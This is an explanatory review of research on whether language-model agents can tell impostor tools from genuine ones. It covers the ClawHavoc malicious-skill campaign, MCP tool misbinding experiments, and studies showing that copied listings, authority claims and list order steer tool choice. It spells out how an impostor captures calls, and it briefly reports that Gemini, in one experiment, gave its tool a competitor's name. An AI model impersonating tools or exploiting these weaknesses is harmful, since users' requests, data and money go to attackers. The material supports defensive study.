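# Can language model agents recognise impersonation among near-identical tools and counterparties?

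## What would it mean for an agent to recognise an impostor?

A language model agent is a language model that acts on a user's behalf by calling tools, browsing websites or sending messages. A tool is any outside function the agent can call, such as a weather lookup or a bank transfer, and its provider is the person or organisation that runs it. Agents choose tools, and judge websites and senders, largely from text that the other party wrote. In impersonation, someone exploits this by passing off a tool, site or message as a genuine party's, and the agent gives the user's request, data or money to the wrong party.

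The ClawHavoc campaign of early 2026 took place in a marketplace for agent add-ons. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent, and its users extend it with packages known as skills, which they find on a site named ClawHub. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, a report from the emergency response team of a Chinese security company, counts at least 1,184 malicious skills in ClawHub's history up to 5 February 2026, under twelve publisher accounts. One account, hightower6eu, uploaded 677 of them. The first appeared on 27 January, and on 31 January alone seven attackers put up 386. Publishing required nothing more than a week-old account on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Koi Security (2026), the firm that discovered and named the campaign, audited all 2,857 skills then on the market and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single operation. (Antiy's higher figure covers everything that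 had ever appeared there, including skills that ClawHub had since removed.)

Koi Security lists 29 skills whose names imitated ClawHub's own command-line tool, among them "clawhubb" and "cllawhub". Most of the others had plausible names for things people want, such as wallet trackers, YouTube summarisers and Google Workspace connectors, often with a random suffix. The trap was aimed at humans. A skill's documentation had a "Prerequisites" section that told the user to install a helper program, which was malware that stole passwords and wallet keys. Since people did much of the choosing and all of the pasting into terminals, the campaign is poor evidence about how well language models tell real from fake, though it is good evidence about the marketplaces agents draw on. Later attacks on such add-ons were larger still. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites one that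 ran through July 2026 and reached more than 1.7 million installations.

### How an agent gets its tools

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to servers that offer tools. The project's main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to its release announcement of 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

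The application that houses the model contains a client, ordinary software that connects to each server and requests a list of its tools. The server returns a listing for each tool. In the example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the listing has a name, "get_weather"; a one-line description of what the tool does; and a schema, which specifies the inputs the tool accepts, here a single required piece of text for the location. The application gives the model the listings along with the user's request. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, in this case "New York". The client sends that call to the server, which runs it, and the model reads whatever the server returns.

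The provider writes every field of the listing, including the name, description and schema, and optional extras such as a display title, an icon and annotations about how the tool behaves. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, points out that the description is free text which the protocol does not validate, and that the schema can contain more free text. The protocol's maintainers require clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Servers also report their own name and version, and Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns developers not to base security decisions on these details, which nobody verifies.

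A tool's name is not enough to identify it. The specification recommends that tool names be unique within a server, though some researchers describe this as a requirement. No such rule applies across servers, and the maintainers give the example of two servers that each offer a tool named "search". They advise the client to tell the two apart, for instance by putting a server identifier in front of each tool name. The server's self-reported name is unsuitable for this, they add, because two servers can report the same one.

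Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, put the gap in symbols. What the model can see of a tool t is

attr(t) = {n(t), d(t), σ(t), m(t)},

that is, its name, description, schema and other metadata. A safer listing would have a fifth member, p(t), the provider's verified identity. The client does know something close to this, since it has to send each call down a particular connection, to a particular web address or a program on the user's own machine. But nothing obliges it to show that to the model, and an address by itself does not establish who is behind it.

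Skills, the kind of add-on in ClawHavoc, reach the model differently but have the same weakness. As Li and colleagues describe it, the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill at startup. When a request comes in, the model uses those descriptions to pick a relevant skill, and only then opens its full instructions. A skill has no schema, and its author writes both the name and the description, so the author controls all the evidence about the skill that the model uses to choose. Li and colleagues add that a deceptive skill can use a lookalike name to get a person to install it and a well-tuned description to get the agent to use it.

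### What counts as impersonation

An impostor is a tool or counterparty that someone falsely presents, openly or by implication, as another, genuine one. A counterparty is anyone the agent deals with other than its user or operator, such as a sender, a seller, a website or another agent. By this definition, "clawhubb" is an impostor. A malicious "solana-wallet-tracker" is a fraud but not an impostor, because it misrepresents its function without claiming anyone else's identity. Much of ClawHavoc was fraud of this kind.

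Misbinding occurs when a request meant for one provider's tool goes to another provider's tool. Anbiaee and colleagues, who induced it in an experiment with five models, stress that the attacker only needs to run a server that the same client can see and write that server's listings. The attacker doesn't need to break into the model, the genuine server or the connection between them.

Impersonation differs from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read, hoping that the model obeys them. An impostor's listing can be free of instructions. If its description is copied word for word from the genuine one, a filter for suspicious commands has nothing to remove. The two do combine in practice, since an impostor may also carry an injection, and researchers have not agreed on the boundary between them. Shen and colleagues group threats by remedy. They class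 name collisions with poisoned descriptions, as manipulation of the text the model reads, because cleaning up that text helps with both. They class server impersonation as a failure of identity, because it calls for some way to prove who runs a server.

An agent can also choose the wrong tool when no one is impersonating anyone. If two companies each offer a "search" tool and the agent calls the wrong one, it has made an ordinary mistake, though possibly a serious one. Any test of recognition should account for honest similarity, because tools that do the same job tend to have similar names and descriptions, and an agent that treats every resemblance as an attack will refuse many honest tools.

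A genuine provider can also turn malicious. Security researchers call it a "rug pull" when a tool's behaviour changes after the user has approved it. Li and colleagues note that approval of a skill attaches to the skill's identity and not to a particular version of its contents, so whoever alters the contents later inherits the approval. Even perfect recognition would not protect an agent in this case, because the provider really is the one the user approved.

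A hijacked account is hard to place on either side of this boundary, because the account is real but the person using it is not its owner. PolySwarm, a threat intelligence firm, raises the possibility that attackers did not originally control some of the accounts behind ClawHavoc. To the agent, a hijacked account looks like a provider gone bad, since its name, history and credentials are all genuine, so it makes sense to classify it as one.

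### Visible, checkable and identical fakes

How hard an impostor is to recognise depends on where it differs from the original.

A *visible* fake differs from the real thing in something the agent can already see, such as the doubled letter in "clawhubb" or one wrong character in a web address. To recognise it, the agent has to pay attention and know the correct form. An agent that has never come across the real name has nothing to compare the misspelling with. One of the 29 lookalikes that Koi Security lists in ClawHavoc had no misspelling and was named "clawhub".

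A *checkable* fake looks right but differs from the real thing in facts that the agent could look up. For example, a skill might be named "google-workspace" followed by a few random characters. The agent can't tell from the name whether Google published it, but the publisher's account might help. An account that uploads hundreds of packages within days does not look like a large firm's official account. The company's documentation may also link to its official tool. Reading the listing more carefully won't expose such a fake, so the agent has to check another source. It also has to know which source to use, because the impostor chooses where any link in the listing leads.

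An *identical* fake matches the original in everything the agent can see or look up. Such a fake is easy to make because the name, description and schema are text that the genuine provider shows to anyone who connects. If an agent chooses between the genuine listing and the copy, presented in random order, it will pick the impostor half the time, whatever rule it follows. A more capable model or a human expert would do no better, because no available information distinguishes the two.

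The agent must then either guess or ask. Clarification, where the agent asks the user which tool they mean, is better when the stakes are high, but it helps only if the user has information the agent lacks. If the agent asks "Did you mean get_weather or get_weather?", the user has to guess too. The user may be able to answer if the question includes the two servers' addresses. Calling a tool to see how it behaves is not a safe alternative, because an impostor receives the user's request and any data sent with it before it returns a result.

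These categories describe the relation between a fake and a reader, so the same fake can move between them. If the client starts labelling each tool with the address its listing came from, two tools that were identical to the model become distinguishable, and perhaps checkable. The basic argument for verifying providers cryptographically is also that it adds a difference, one an impostor cannot copy.

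### Telling discernment from caution

An agent that flags 98 per cent of impostors may not be good at recognising them, since an agent that flags everything would catch 100 per cent. Signal detection theory addresses this problem. Psychologists developed it to study how people perceive faint signals, and researchers have since used it to study how people sort real from fake. *Finding counterfeited banknotes* applied it to people who examined 20 counterfeit and 40 genuine notes, counting each counterfeit they caught as a hit and each genuine note they rejected as a false alarm. Both rates matter, because central banks do not reimburse anyone for a counterfeit, and cash stops being useful if people keep rejecting genuine notes. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* scored people's judgements of 40 emails in the same way, with phishing emails as the signal.

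For agents, let H be the hit rate, the share of impostors that the agent flags or avoids, and F the false alarm rate, the share of genuine tools or counterparties that it wrongly flags or avoids. The theory pictures each tool as giving off a certain amount of evidence of fakery. Genuine tools scatter around a mean of 0 and impostors around a higher mean, d′, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The agent flags a tool when the evidence exceeds some threshold k. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then F = 1 − Φ(k) and H = 1 − Φ(k − d′). Writing z for the inverse of Φ, which turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, these become z(F) = −k and z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

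d′ = z(H) − z(F).

This is discernment, the distance between genuine and fake as the agent perceives them. The sum of the two gives the position of the threshold instead:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)] = k − d′/2.

The criterion, c, measures how reluctant the agent is to flag anything. It is zero when the threshold lies midway between the two means, positive when the agent is more reluctant than that, and negative when it is less reluctant.

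A hypothetical agent catches 90 per cent of impostors and wrongly flags 10 per cent of genuine tools. Since z(0.90) is about 1.28 and z(0.10) about −1.28, its d′ is about 2.56 and its c is 0. Its developers then train it on warnings about fraud, and it now catches 98 per cent of impostors but also flags 35 per cent of genuine tools. Since z(0.98) is about 2.05 and z(0.35) about −0.39, its d′ is now about 2.44 and its c about −0.83.

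| Invented agent | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 | 0 |
| After training | 0.98 | 0.35 | 2.44 | −0.83 |
| What the developers wanted | 0.98 | 0.10 | 3.34 | −0.39 |

The trained agent catches more impostors, but it is no better at telling them from genuine parties, and if anything slightly worse. If the training had shifted only the threshold, a hit rate of 98 per cent would have come with a false alarm rate of about 31 per cent instead of 35. Its developers could have got nearly the same result by telling the original agent to flag more. Whether the change was worth making depends on how much harm a missed impostor does compared with an obstructed honest task, which d′ does not measure.

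Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that when people on a long watch detect fewer targets, the detection rate alone cannot show whether they have become worse at seeing targets or more reluctant to report them. False alarms separate the two explanations, because they rise when sensitivity falls and drop when people become more reluctant to report. Skinner and Giesbrecht also warn that false alarms that start near zero have no room to fall, which makes the two explanations indistinguishable again. A test of agents has the same problem if the genuine tools are all obviously genuine. A test that contains only impostors is worse, because it cannot measure the false-alarm rate F at all.

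Small tests also make d′ harder to estimate. The z of exactly 0 or 1 is infinite, so d′ can't be computed for an agent that never flags a genuine tool. A common remedy, which the neuroscience paper *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* used, is to add half an event to each count and one to each total before dividing. No false alarms in 20 trials then becomes 0.5/21, or about 0.024, while none in 200 becomes about 0.0025. The difference in the number of trials alone changes the estimated d′ by roughly 0.8, so an estimate from a couple of dozen trials has a wide margin of error.

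Agents can also ask for clarification, which the basic theory leaves out. An agent that asks every time two tools look alike will avoid nearly every impostor but interrupt a good deal of legitimate work, so evaluations should count questions separately from hits and false alarms.

A single d′ also depends on which fakes the tester chose. An agent might score well on misspelt names, poorly on fakes it would have had to look up, and somewhere in between on a test that mixes them. An identical fake gives the agent the same evidence as the original, so H equals F and d′ is 0 for any model. Training can still change c, but an agent that learns to flag 98 per cent of perfect copies will also flag 98 per cent of the originals.

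## How do models choose between tools that do the same job?

When two tools can both do what the user asked, an agent's choice between them is usually far from random, and an impostor can exploit whatever influences it. For example, if a model tends to call the tool listed first or the one with the most flattering description, an impostor with either feature can be called even when the model has no other reason to choose it. Researchers have mostly measured these tendencies in sets of tools that contained no impostor.

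### Wrong tools and arbitrary choices

An agent fails at its task if it calls a calendar tool to search someone's email, but not if it calls one of two equally good weather tools, even if it calls the same one every time. Tests can fail to separate these cases because the tester has to decide in advance which calls count as correct.

Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, gave four models 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files, along with 100 invented tools. Each task had one intended sequence of calls, such as finding an event and then updating it. Many of the tools were distractors, including tools that did the wrong thing in the right domain, tools that were useful only at a later step, and near-duplicates, such as "search_email_ids" beside "search_emails". With all 100 tools visible, the models completed 83 per cent of the tasks and made 1.25 wrong calls per task. Babu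 and Iyer report no separate result for the near-duplicates, so these figures don't show how often the models called one by mistake.

The average also combines very different results. Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task, while Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 48 per cent. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite also completed every task, but averaged 1.10 calls per task that were scored as wrong. Babu and Iyer acknowledge that their scoring may penalise valid alternative routes, so some of these calls may have been harmless. Their remedy was software that works out the shortest route to the goal from what each tool needs and produces, then shows the model only the next tool on that route. Success rose to 99 per cent. The method would not help against a perfect copy, which would be listed as needing and producing the same things as the original. The software breaks ties by a fixed rule, so one of the two would presumably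 get every call.

Similar names cause mistakes in small models. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, which picked a wrong or non-existent tool in 19 to 23 per cent of ordinary cases. Adding tools with similar names and different functions raised the error rate to between 36 and 38 per cent. Renaming the correct tool raised it more, to between 48 and 50 per cent, probably because models expect certain names. When the researchers hid the tool list and asked six models to write a call, each model tended to produce the same tool name repeatedly. Five published methods for reducing such errors all worked on the original listings but made errors more frequent when the correct tool was renamed.

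Honest tools can also have descriptions that overlap too much. In an example from *JTPRO* (Ghoshal, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), an agent had both "get_all_countries" and "get_countries_list", and it chose the general one for a question about investments. Adding a short rule to each description about when to use that tool fixed the problem. This works because the two tools have different purposes. If one were a copy of the other, both descriptions would contain the same rule.

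### Preferences among equivalent tools

To measure arbitrary preference, a researcher needs interchangeable tools. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, took theirs from RapidAPI, a commercial marketplace. They converted each listing into a vector of numbers, so that listings with similar meanings were close together. For a common task such as weather forecasting, they collected the nearest listings and had GPT-4 repeatedly remove any tool that could not do the same job as the others. A final check by hand left ten clusters of five tools. GPT-4 also wrote 100 requests per cluster that any of the five tools could meet, and the researchers removed those that favoured one provider. Seven models then handled each request five times, with the list rotated so that every tool came first once.

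If a cluster has K tools and Pᵢ is the share of calls that go to tool i, the bias towards particular tools is

δ_tool = ½ Σᵢ |Pᵢ − 1/K|.

This is the share of calls that would have to move to a different tool for the split to be even. It is 0 for an even split and 0.8 if one tool out of five gets every call. The same formula applied to list positions gives δ_pos, and the overall score is the average of the two.

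Overall scores ran from 0.25 for the largest Qwen3 model to 0.38 for GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. Even a model that always called the same tool, wherever it stood in the list, would score only 0.4 overall, the average of 0.8 for tools and 0 for positions. A model that always called the first tool in the list would also score 0.4. GPT-4.1 mini was therefore about as far from an even split as a model that followed either rule rigidly. In most clusters, the models strongly favoured either one tool or one position, which suggests that they chose by position when no tool stood out.

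Blankenstein and colleagues had less success explaining why models favoured certain tools. They recorded seven features of each listing, including its length, its age, its number of promotional words, and how closely its description matched the requests in meaning. Closeness of meaning was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.41 for Qwen and 0.33 for Gemini, but only 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini. The number of promotional words predicted almost nothing. Together, the seven features explained 14 per cent of the variation in GPT-4.1 mini's choices and less than 40 per cent for any model.

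Their experiments were more informative than the correlations. When they replaced the descriptions of tools and their parameters with random characters, an average of 45 per cent of Gemini's calls moved to a different tool. Scrambling names alone had smaller and less consistent effects. Without the meaningful text, the models' choices became more lopsided, so the models must also have been using cues that the researchers had not identified. Training data is one possible source of these preferences. After Blankenstein and colleagues gave a small Qwen model extra training on 3.5 million tokens of text about a single language-detection tool, that tool's share of calls rose from 0.6 to 12.8 per cent. A famous provider may already have a similar advantage, and an impostor that copies its listing might inherit it, though the researchers did not test a copy.

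The models mostly preferred the same tools, except for GPT-3.5 and ToolLLaMA. Even so, different model families have recognisably different preferences among equivalent tools. *AgentProv* (2026) describes a method that uses these differences to audit which model a company is really serving.

The schema turns out to matter a great deal as well. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, examined listings from five registries and found 169 tools named "send_email" with 78 different sets of inputs between them. They then ran five models in August and September 2026, offering them tools that differed in a single part of the listing. To separate the effect of that part from the effect of order, they fitted the model

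Pr(choose i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ).

Here xᵢ is 1 if tool i has one version of the part and 0 if it has the other, β is the effect of having the first version, and γᵢ is the effect of being at position i. Among the statistically clear results, the median β was 3.82 for schemas, which multiplies a tool's odds of selection by about 46, and 1.48 for server names, which multiplies them by about 4.4. Tool names rarely had a clear effect. Descriptions that explained the inputs often improved a tool's odds.

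In one comparison, two email tools differed only in what they called the field for the recipient. Changing "to" into "recipient_id" cut a tool's share to between 1 and 10 per cent, while changing it into "receiver" left it between 35 and 51 per cent. Li, Qiao and Gao suggest that "recipient_id" sounds like an account identifier and not an email address. Giving both tools the same explanation of the field removed the penalty. The models were therefore making a reasonable guess about fit, which happened to be wrong because both tools would have worked. (Blankenstein and colleagues found parameters to be the least influential part of a listing, but they scrambled only the text that explains each parameter, and left its name and the structure alone.)

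If an impostor copies its target exactly, including the schema, every xᵢ in the formula is the same, so β cancels out and the choice depends only on position.

### Identical listings and list order

In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, two identical listings and told them to call exactly one. Each model chose the first about 86 per cent of the time. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, found a similar pattern in older models. GPT-4.1 correctly used the first of two functionally identical tools in 80.2 per cent of cases and the second in 13.6 per cent, while Qwen2.5-7B never used the second. Their tools had names ending in 1 and 2, which may explain some of this gap, because Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) later found in *ToolTweak* that such a number can shift the choice by itself.

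Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed opposite order preferences in two studies. In an exploratory comparison, Wang found that it chose the first of two neutral listings only 21 per cent of the time. Li, Qiao and Gao gave it pairs of tools for placing an order, and it chose the first-listed tool every time when the two differed only in their names or descriptions. The tasks were different, and Wang forced the model to call a tool while Li, Qiao and Gao let it decline. Neither study shows which difference was responsible. It seems safer to assume that a model's order preference depends on the setup than to treat it as a fixed trait of the model.

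The preference for a position largely disappears when the request gives a good reason to choose one tool. Li, Qiao and Gao asked for an email with someone copied in, and only one of the two tools had a field for that. All five models chose that tool in every valid trial, even when it was listed second. Without that requirement, the models went back to picking the first-listed tool between 81 and 100 per cent of the time. In Wang's tests, order made no difference to GPT-5.4-nano's choice when one tool did not cover the country or language in the request.

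If a client always lists its tools in the same order, whether the genuine tool or a perfect copy gets most of the calls depends on which comes first. Shuffling the list reduces the impostor's share of calls from 86 per cent to half, which is still bad.

### Praise, claims and limits

A provider that cannot influence the order of the tools can still edit its own description. Wang built pairs of listings that differed in one respect and fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance. Some descriptions contained praise that nobody could check: superlatives, claims of popularity, endorsements or promises of happy users. All four kinds together raised a tool's share from 53 to 96 per cent with GPT-5.4-nano and from 47 to 90 per cent with GPT-5.4-mini. A checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, added 28 percentage points with nano and 40 with mini, about as much as a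 single superlative (31 and 39).

The models thus gave checkable claims no more weight than praise. This may be less of a mistake than it seems, because neither model could check claims during the test. Preferring checkable claims helps an agent only if it or someone else sometimes checks them.

Wang also held back three applications and ran them once, after finishing the analysis of the others. The combined praise still added 35 points with nano and 31 with mini. No single kind of praise had a statistically significant effect in these three applications after correction for multiple tests, but the tests were small enough to miss an effect of 15 points.

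In the comparisons so far, both tools could do the job. Wang then put the praise on a tool that could not. When the tool could not handle that kind of request, as with a question about Nairobi and a weather service that covered only the United States, praise never led either model to choose it. When the tool's numerical limit was too small for the task, praise raised how often nano chose it from 16 to 51 per cent, and how often mini did from 0 to 21 per cent. The worst case was a 300 MB file, with one tool limited to 5 MB and the other to 2 GB. Nano chose the 5 MB tool half the time without praise and 80 per cent of the time with it. Nano did much better with email, where the request and the limit both counted recipients, and praise raised its error rate from 0 to 20 per cent.

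Wang made this split between kinds of limit after seeing the data, and it rests on only four applications for nano and two for mini, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. Still, it seems plausible that praise does the most harm when the comparison takes some work. Praise barely moved either model towards tools that required needless access to personal data, but in those trials the user's request explicitly said that no personal data was necessary.

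Faghih and colleagues had earlier found even larger effects. Each of their tests offered a model an original tool and a duplicate with an edited description, in both orders. With the most effective combination of edits, both GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used the duplicate more than eleven times as often as the original (75.6 per cent against 6.2 for GPT-4.1). Individual edits worked on some models but not others. Mentioning a well-known company, for instance, increased GPT-4.1's use of the duplicate but barely increased Qwen2.5-7B's. Of the ten models compared, o4-mini, which was built to reason before answering, was the most easily swayed by assertive claims.

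These results appear to contradict BiasBusters, where promotional words barely predicted which tools models chose. The experiments by Faghih et al. and Wang are better evidence on this point because they changed only the wording. BiasBusters used tools from a real marketplace, which differ in many respects at once, and it had only 50 of them, so a correlation weaker than about 0.28 would not have reached significance.

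Sneh and colleagues tested how much a provider could increase its tool's share of calls by manipulating the tool's name and description. They used the BiasBusters tasks, which offer five tools each, so an average tool started with about 20 per cent of the calls. Manipulation raised this to 81.6 per cent with DeepSeek's chat model and 73.6 per cent with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B, but only to 34 per cent with Llama 3.1. A fixed piece of promotional text did better than their automated attack on five of the six models, so a provider would not need a sophisticated method.

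In a few runs of the experiments, Gemini came close to impersonation. It was one of the models that wrote the manipulated listings, which were supposed to make a tool more attractive. When it failed to do that, it gave its tool a competitor's name. The software rejected the change because, unlike the Model Context Protocol, it did not allow duplicate names.

Honest providers also have reason to add praise to their listings. Wang models a registry with two tools as a prisoner's dilemma. If praise raises a tool's chance of selection, each provider gains by adding it whatever the other does, but once both have added it, their shares are equal again and each has paid for the text. Given the effect measured for nano, a provider would gain from adding praise at a cost of up to 92 per cent of the value of its fair share of traffic. If honest providers do this, an impostor's exaggerations will not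 stand out.

### What reduces the effects

Blankenstein and colleagues proposed having a small model list the tools that can do the job, then having the software pick one of them at random. With Qwen3-14B as the filter, 99.6 per cent of the tools listed were suitable, and the list included 89 per cent of all the suitable ones. GPT-4.1 mini's overall bias score fell from 0.380 to 0.094. This is a good remedy for unfair competition between honest providers, but it gives an impostor that copies a tool perfectly the same share of calls as the original, because the two look equally suitable. Four copies beside one original would together get 80 per cent of the calls.

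Other defences rewrite or filter the tool descriptions. Sneh and colleagues had the model rewrite every description in neutral language before choosing. This cut the success rate of the fixed promotional text from 89 to 23 per cent with Grok 3 Mini, close to the starting point of 20. The success rate of their own attack fell less, from 82 to 49 per cent with DeepSeek and from 74 to 63 with gpt-oss-20B, and it recovered some of the loss when they tailored it to the defence. They also tried filtering out descriptions with unusual perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. This failed because the manipulated descriptions were about as predictable as ordinary ones.

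Wang tried presenting limits as separate, structured fields. When the right choice depended on a number, nano chose the capable tool 49 per cent of the time from prose with praise and 84 per cent from prose without it, compared with 75 per cent from fields with praise and 88 per cent from fields alone. Most of the benefit therefore came from weakening the effect of the praise or removing it. A "Sponsored" label made four of five models choose the promoted tool less often, by 26 to 34 percentage points. A warning in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) that some tools belonged to commercial partners had a clear effect only on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

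Labels and fields are reliable only if someone fills them in truthfully. Wang notes that registries would have to verify the fields, but did not test how. Faghih and colleagues argue that making models less sensitive to wording can only partly solve the problem, because nothing ties a description to what the tool does. They propose giving the model a record of each tool's past behaviour, compiled by a trusted third party or by agreement among many agents. To prevent impersonation, someone would still have to make sure that the record belongs to the tool in the list.

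### Which findings hold for models of late 2026?

Failures of competence may fade faster than arbitrary preferences, because developers can reward the right choice in training when one tool is right and the other wrong. When two tools are equivalent, either choice earns the same reward, so training on task success does not discourage a habit such as picking the first. The evidence fits this so far. Claude Sonnet 4 already completed all of Babu and Iyer's tasks, and the five models that Li, Qiao and Gao tested in August and September 2026 never missed the tool that could copy someone in. Yet when two order-placing tools differed only in their names, the same five models chose the first 92 to 100 per cent of the time.

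That study is the best recent retest of order effects in tool choice, but it ran its models with extended reasoning off or at a minimum, and it did not include the strongest models of late 2026. Studies of related problems have had mixed results. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) swapped the order of two conflicting documents on an otherwise identical page of search results. The swap shifted the answers of nine out of ten models by between 7.6 and 66 points, though the effect on Anthropic's Fable was uncertain because some responses were missing. When the models received all the documents in full at the start, only one showed a detectable order effect. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most models showed little preference for items near the top of a randomly ordered list, and less than people did. Order effects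 evidently depend on how an agent encounters its options, so results from one setting may not apply to another.

Recent models also still prefer particular providers, at least outside tool lists. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) reports that agents searching the web favour items from some sources over items from others that meet the request equally well.

The evidence on praise is more limited. Wang's main results come from two small models. The most capable model in the exploratory comparison of five was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which favoured sales-heavy descriptions less than the others did. Wang registered a hypothesis about reasoning traces but never tested it. The results for o4-mini suggest that reasoning does not guarantee resistance, but that model dates from 2025, and no published experiment since then seems to have measured the effect of praise on the strongest reasoning models.

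No one appears to have retested the eleven-fold effect found by Faghih and colleagues, the attacks by Sneh and colleagues or the remedy from BiasBusters on strong models. No study yet reports a separate result for near-duplicate tools on any strong model. The experiments on tool order all used lists that the researchers had arranged, so it is unknown how often a real client puts a newcomer's tool ahead of an established one.

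## How often does an impostor tool get chosen?

Some models choose an impostor every time when it copies a genuine tool's name, description and inputs, while others mostly ask the user a question instead. The most direct evidence is the misbinding experiment by Anbiaee and colleagues, which gave models one genuine tool and one impostor and varied only the impostor's listing.

### One genuine tool and one impostor

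The genuine server offered a tool named "data_fetch_and_store", which fetched a dataset and stored it at a given destination. The attacker's server also offered one tool, and the researchers varied its name, description and schema. The name was either identical to the genuine one or unrelated to the task. The description was unrelated, copied word for word, or "authority-enhanced", meaning it described the same job and added claims such as official verification or enterprise approval. The schema was either compatible, accepting a dataset and a destination as the genuine tool did, or incompatible, requiring inputs unrelated to the task. These options make twelve combinations.

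Anbiaee and colleagues wrote ten requests for the same job and ran each one five times on five models: Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.7 Max. Each model faced each combination in 50 trials. The user always wanted the genuine provider. The model could call the genuine tool, call the impostor, or ask which provider the user meant. The count of questions also includes trials in which the model declined to choose. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model chose the impostor, with the percentage in which it asked in brackets.

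| Name | Description | Schema | GPT-5.4 | Claude | Gemini | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Copied | Compatible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Unrelated | Authority | Compatible | 4 | 0 (22) | 42 (56) | 20 | 50 |
| Identical | Unrelated | Incompatible | 2 | 0 (2) | 0 (20) | 0 | 0 |
| Identical | Unrelated | Compatible | 12 | 0 (22) | 60 (22) | 40 | 28 |
| Identical | Copied | Incompatible | 0 | 0 (22) | 0 (46) | 0 | 0 |
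| Identical | Copied | Compatible | 100 | 6 (94) | 84 (16) | 100 | 100 |
| Identical | Authority | Incompatible | 4 | 0 (24) | 2 (52) | 18 | 56 |
| Identical | Authority | Compatible | 96 | 26 (74) | 70 (30) | 100 | 100 |

In the four combinations that the table omits, all with an unrelated name, every model chose the genuine tool every time.

When the impostor shared only the genuine tool's name, the models made one wrong choice in 250 trials. When it matched in all three respects, no model ever called the genuine tool. GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 chose the impostor every time without asking. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it in 84 per cent of trials and asked in the rest, while Claude Sonnet 5 chose it in 6 per cent and asked in 94 per cent.

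### What the impostor has to match

The schema made the biggest difference. When the name and description were both copied, an impostor with an incompatible schema was chosen in none of its 250 trials, while one with a compatible schema was chosen in 78 per cent. Avoiding the incompatible tool was sensible, because the request mentioned a dataset and a destination and the tool had no fields for them. But the models were judging whether the tool fitted the request, not who ran it, and an attacker can copy the schema too.

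The models never chose an impostor that had a compatible schema but an unrelated name and description. Four of the five also rejected an impostor with a compatible schema and a copied description if its name suggested a different kind of task. It seems that the models picked whichever tool best fitted the request, and that an attacker only had to remove every reason to prefer the original.

The clear exception was an impostor with the right name and inputs but a description of an unrelated job, which gave the models a good reason to reject it. Gemini still chose it 60 per cent of the time, Qwen 40 per cent, DeepSeek 28 per cent and GPT-5.4 12 per cent. These choices were plain mistakes, and they are better evidence of poor judgement than the rates of 100 per cent, because the listing contained the information needed to avoid them.

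Claims of authority could make models choose the impostor more often even without a matching name. Replacing the copied description with one that added such claims raised the impostor's share from 0 to 42 per cent with Gemini, from 0 to 20 with Qwen and from 22 to 50 with DeepSeek. Claude never chose this impostor, but it asked questions in 22 per cent of trials, up from none. When the schema was incompatible and the name unrelated, the same claims had no effect on any model.

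Anbiaee and colleagues repeated the test with five unrelated names and then with five versions of the authority claim. The wording of the claim made little difference. The name mattered more for GPT-5.4, which chose the impostor 25 per cent of the time on average, but never with one of the names. DeepSeek's average was 70 per cent. A single rate for "an unrelated name" therefore leaves out a good deal of variation.

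The authority claim had its most worrying effect on Claude, the most cautious model. When the two listings otherwise matched, the claim raised Claude's wrong choices from 6 to 26 per cent and lowered the rate at which it asked a question from 94 to 74 per cent. Without the claim, Claude had no basis for choosing between the listings, so it usually asked. The claim seems to have given it a false reason to choose.

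### What does a rate of 100 per cent measure?

The five models picked one of the two fully matching tools 195 times, and every time they picked the impostor. If the listings had been identical and in random order, about half of those calls would have gone to the genuine tool, so something in the set-up must have consistently favoured the impostor.

The models cannot have chosen the impostor because it was false, since nothing in the listing showed that it was. A d′ calculated from these results would be strongly negative, which would wrongly suggest that the models recognised the genuine tool and deliberately avoided it. The figure of 100 per cent measures how exposed a user was in this particular arrangement, where nothing prevented the call, rather than how poorly the models tell the tools apart.

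List order is the most obvious possible explanation. The models that Li, Qiao and Gao tested nearly always chose the first of two near-identical tools. A model with that habit would choose the impostor nearly 100 per cent of the time if the impostor always came first, and almost never if the genuine tool did. Anbiaee and colleagues do not report how they ordered the tools or whether they varied the order. Small differences in the schemas are another possible explanation, since a compatible schema had to accept the relevant inputs but did not have to match the genuine one word for word.

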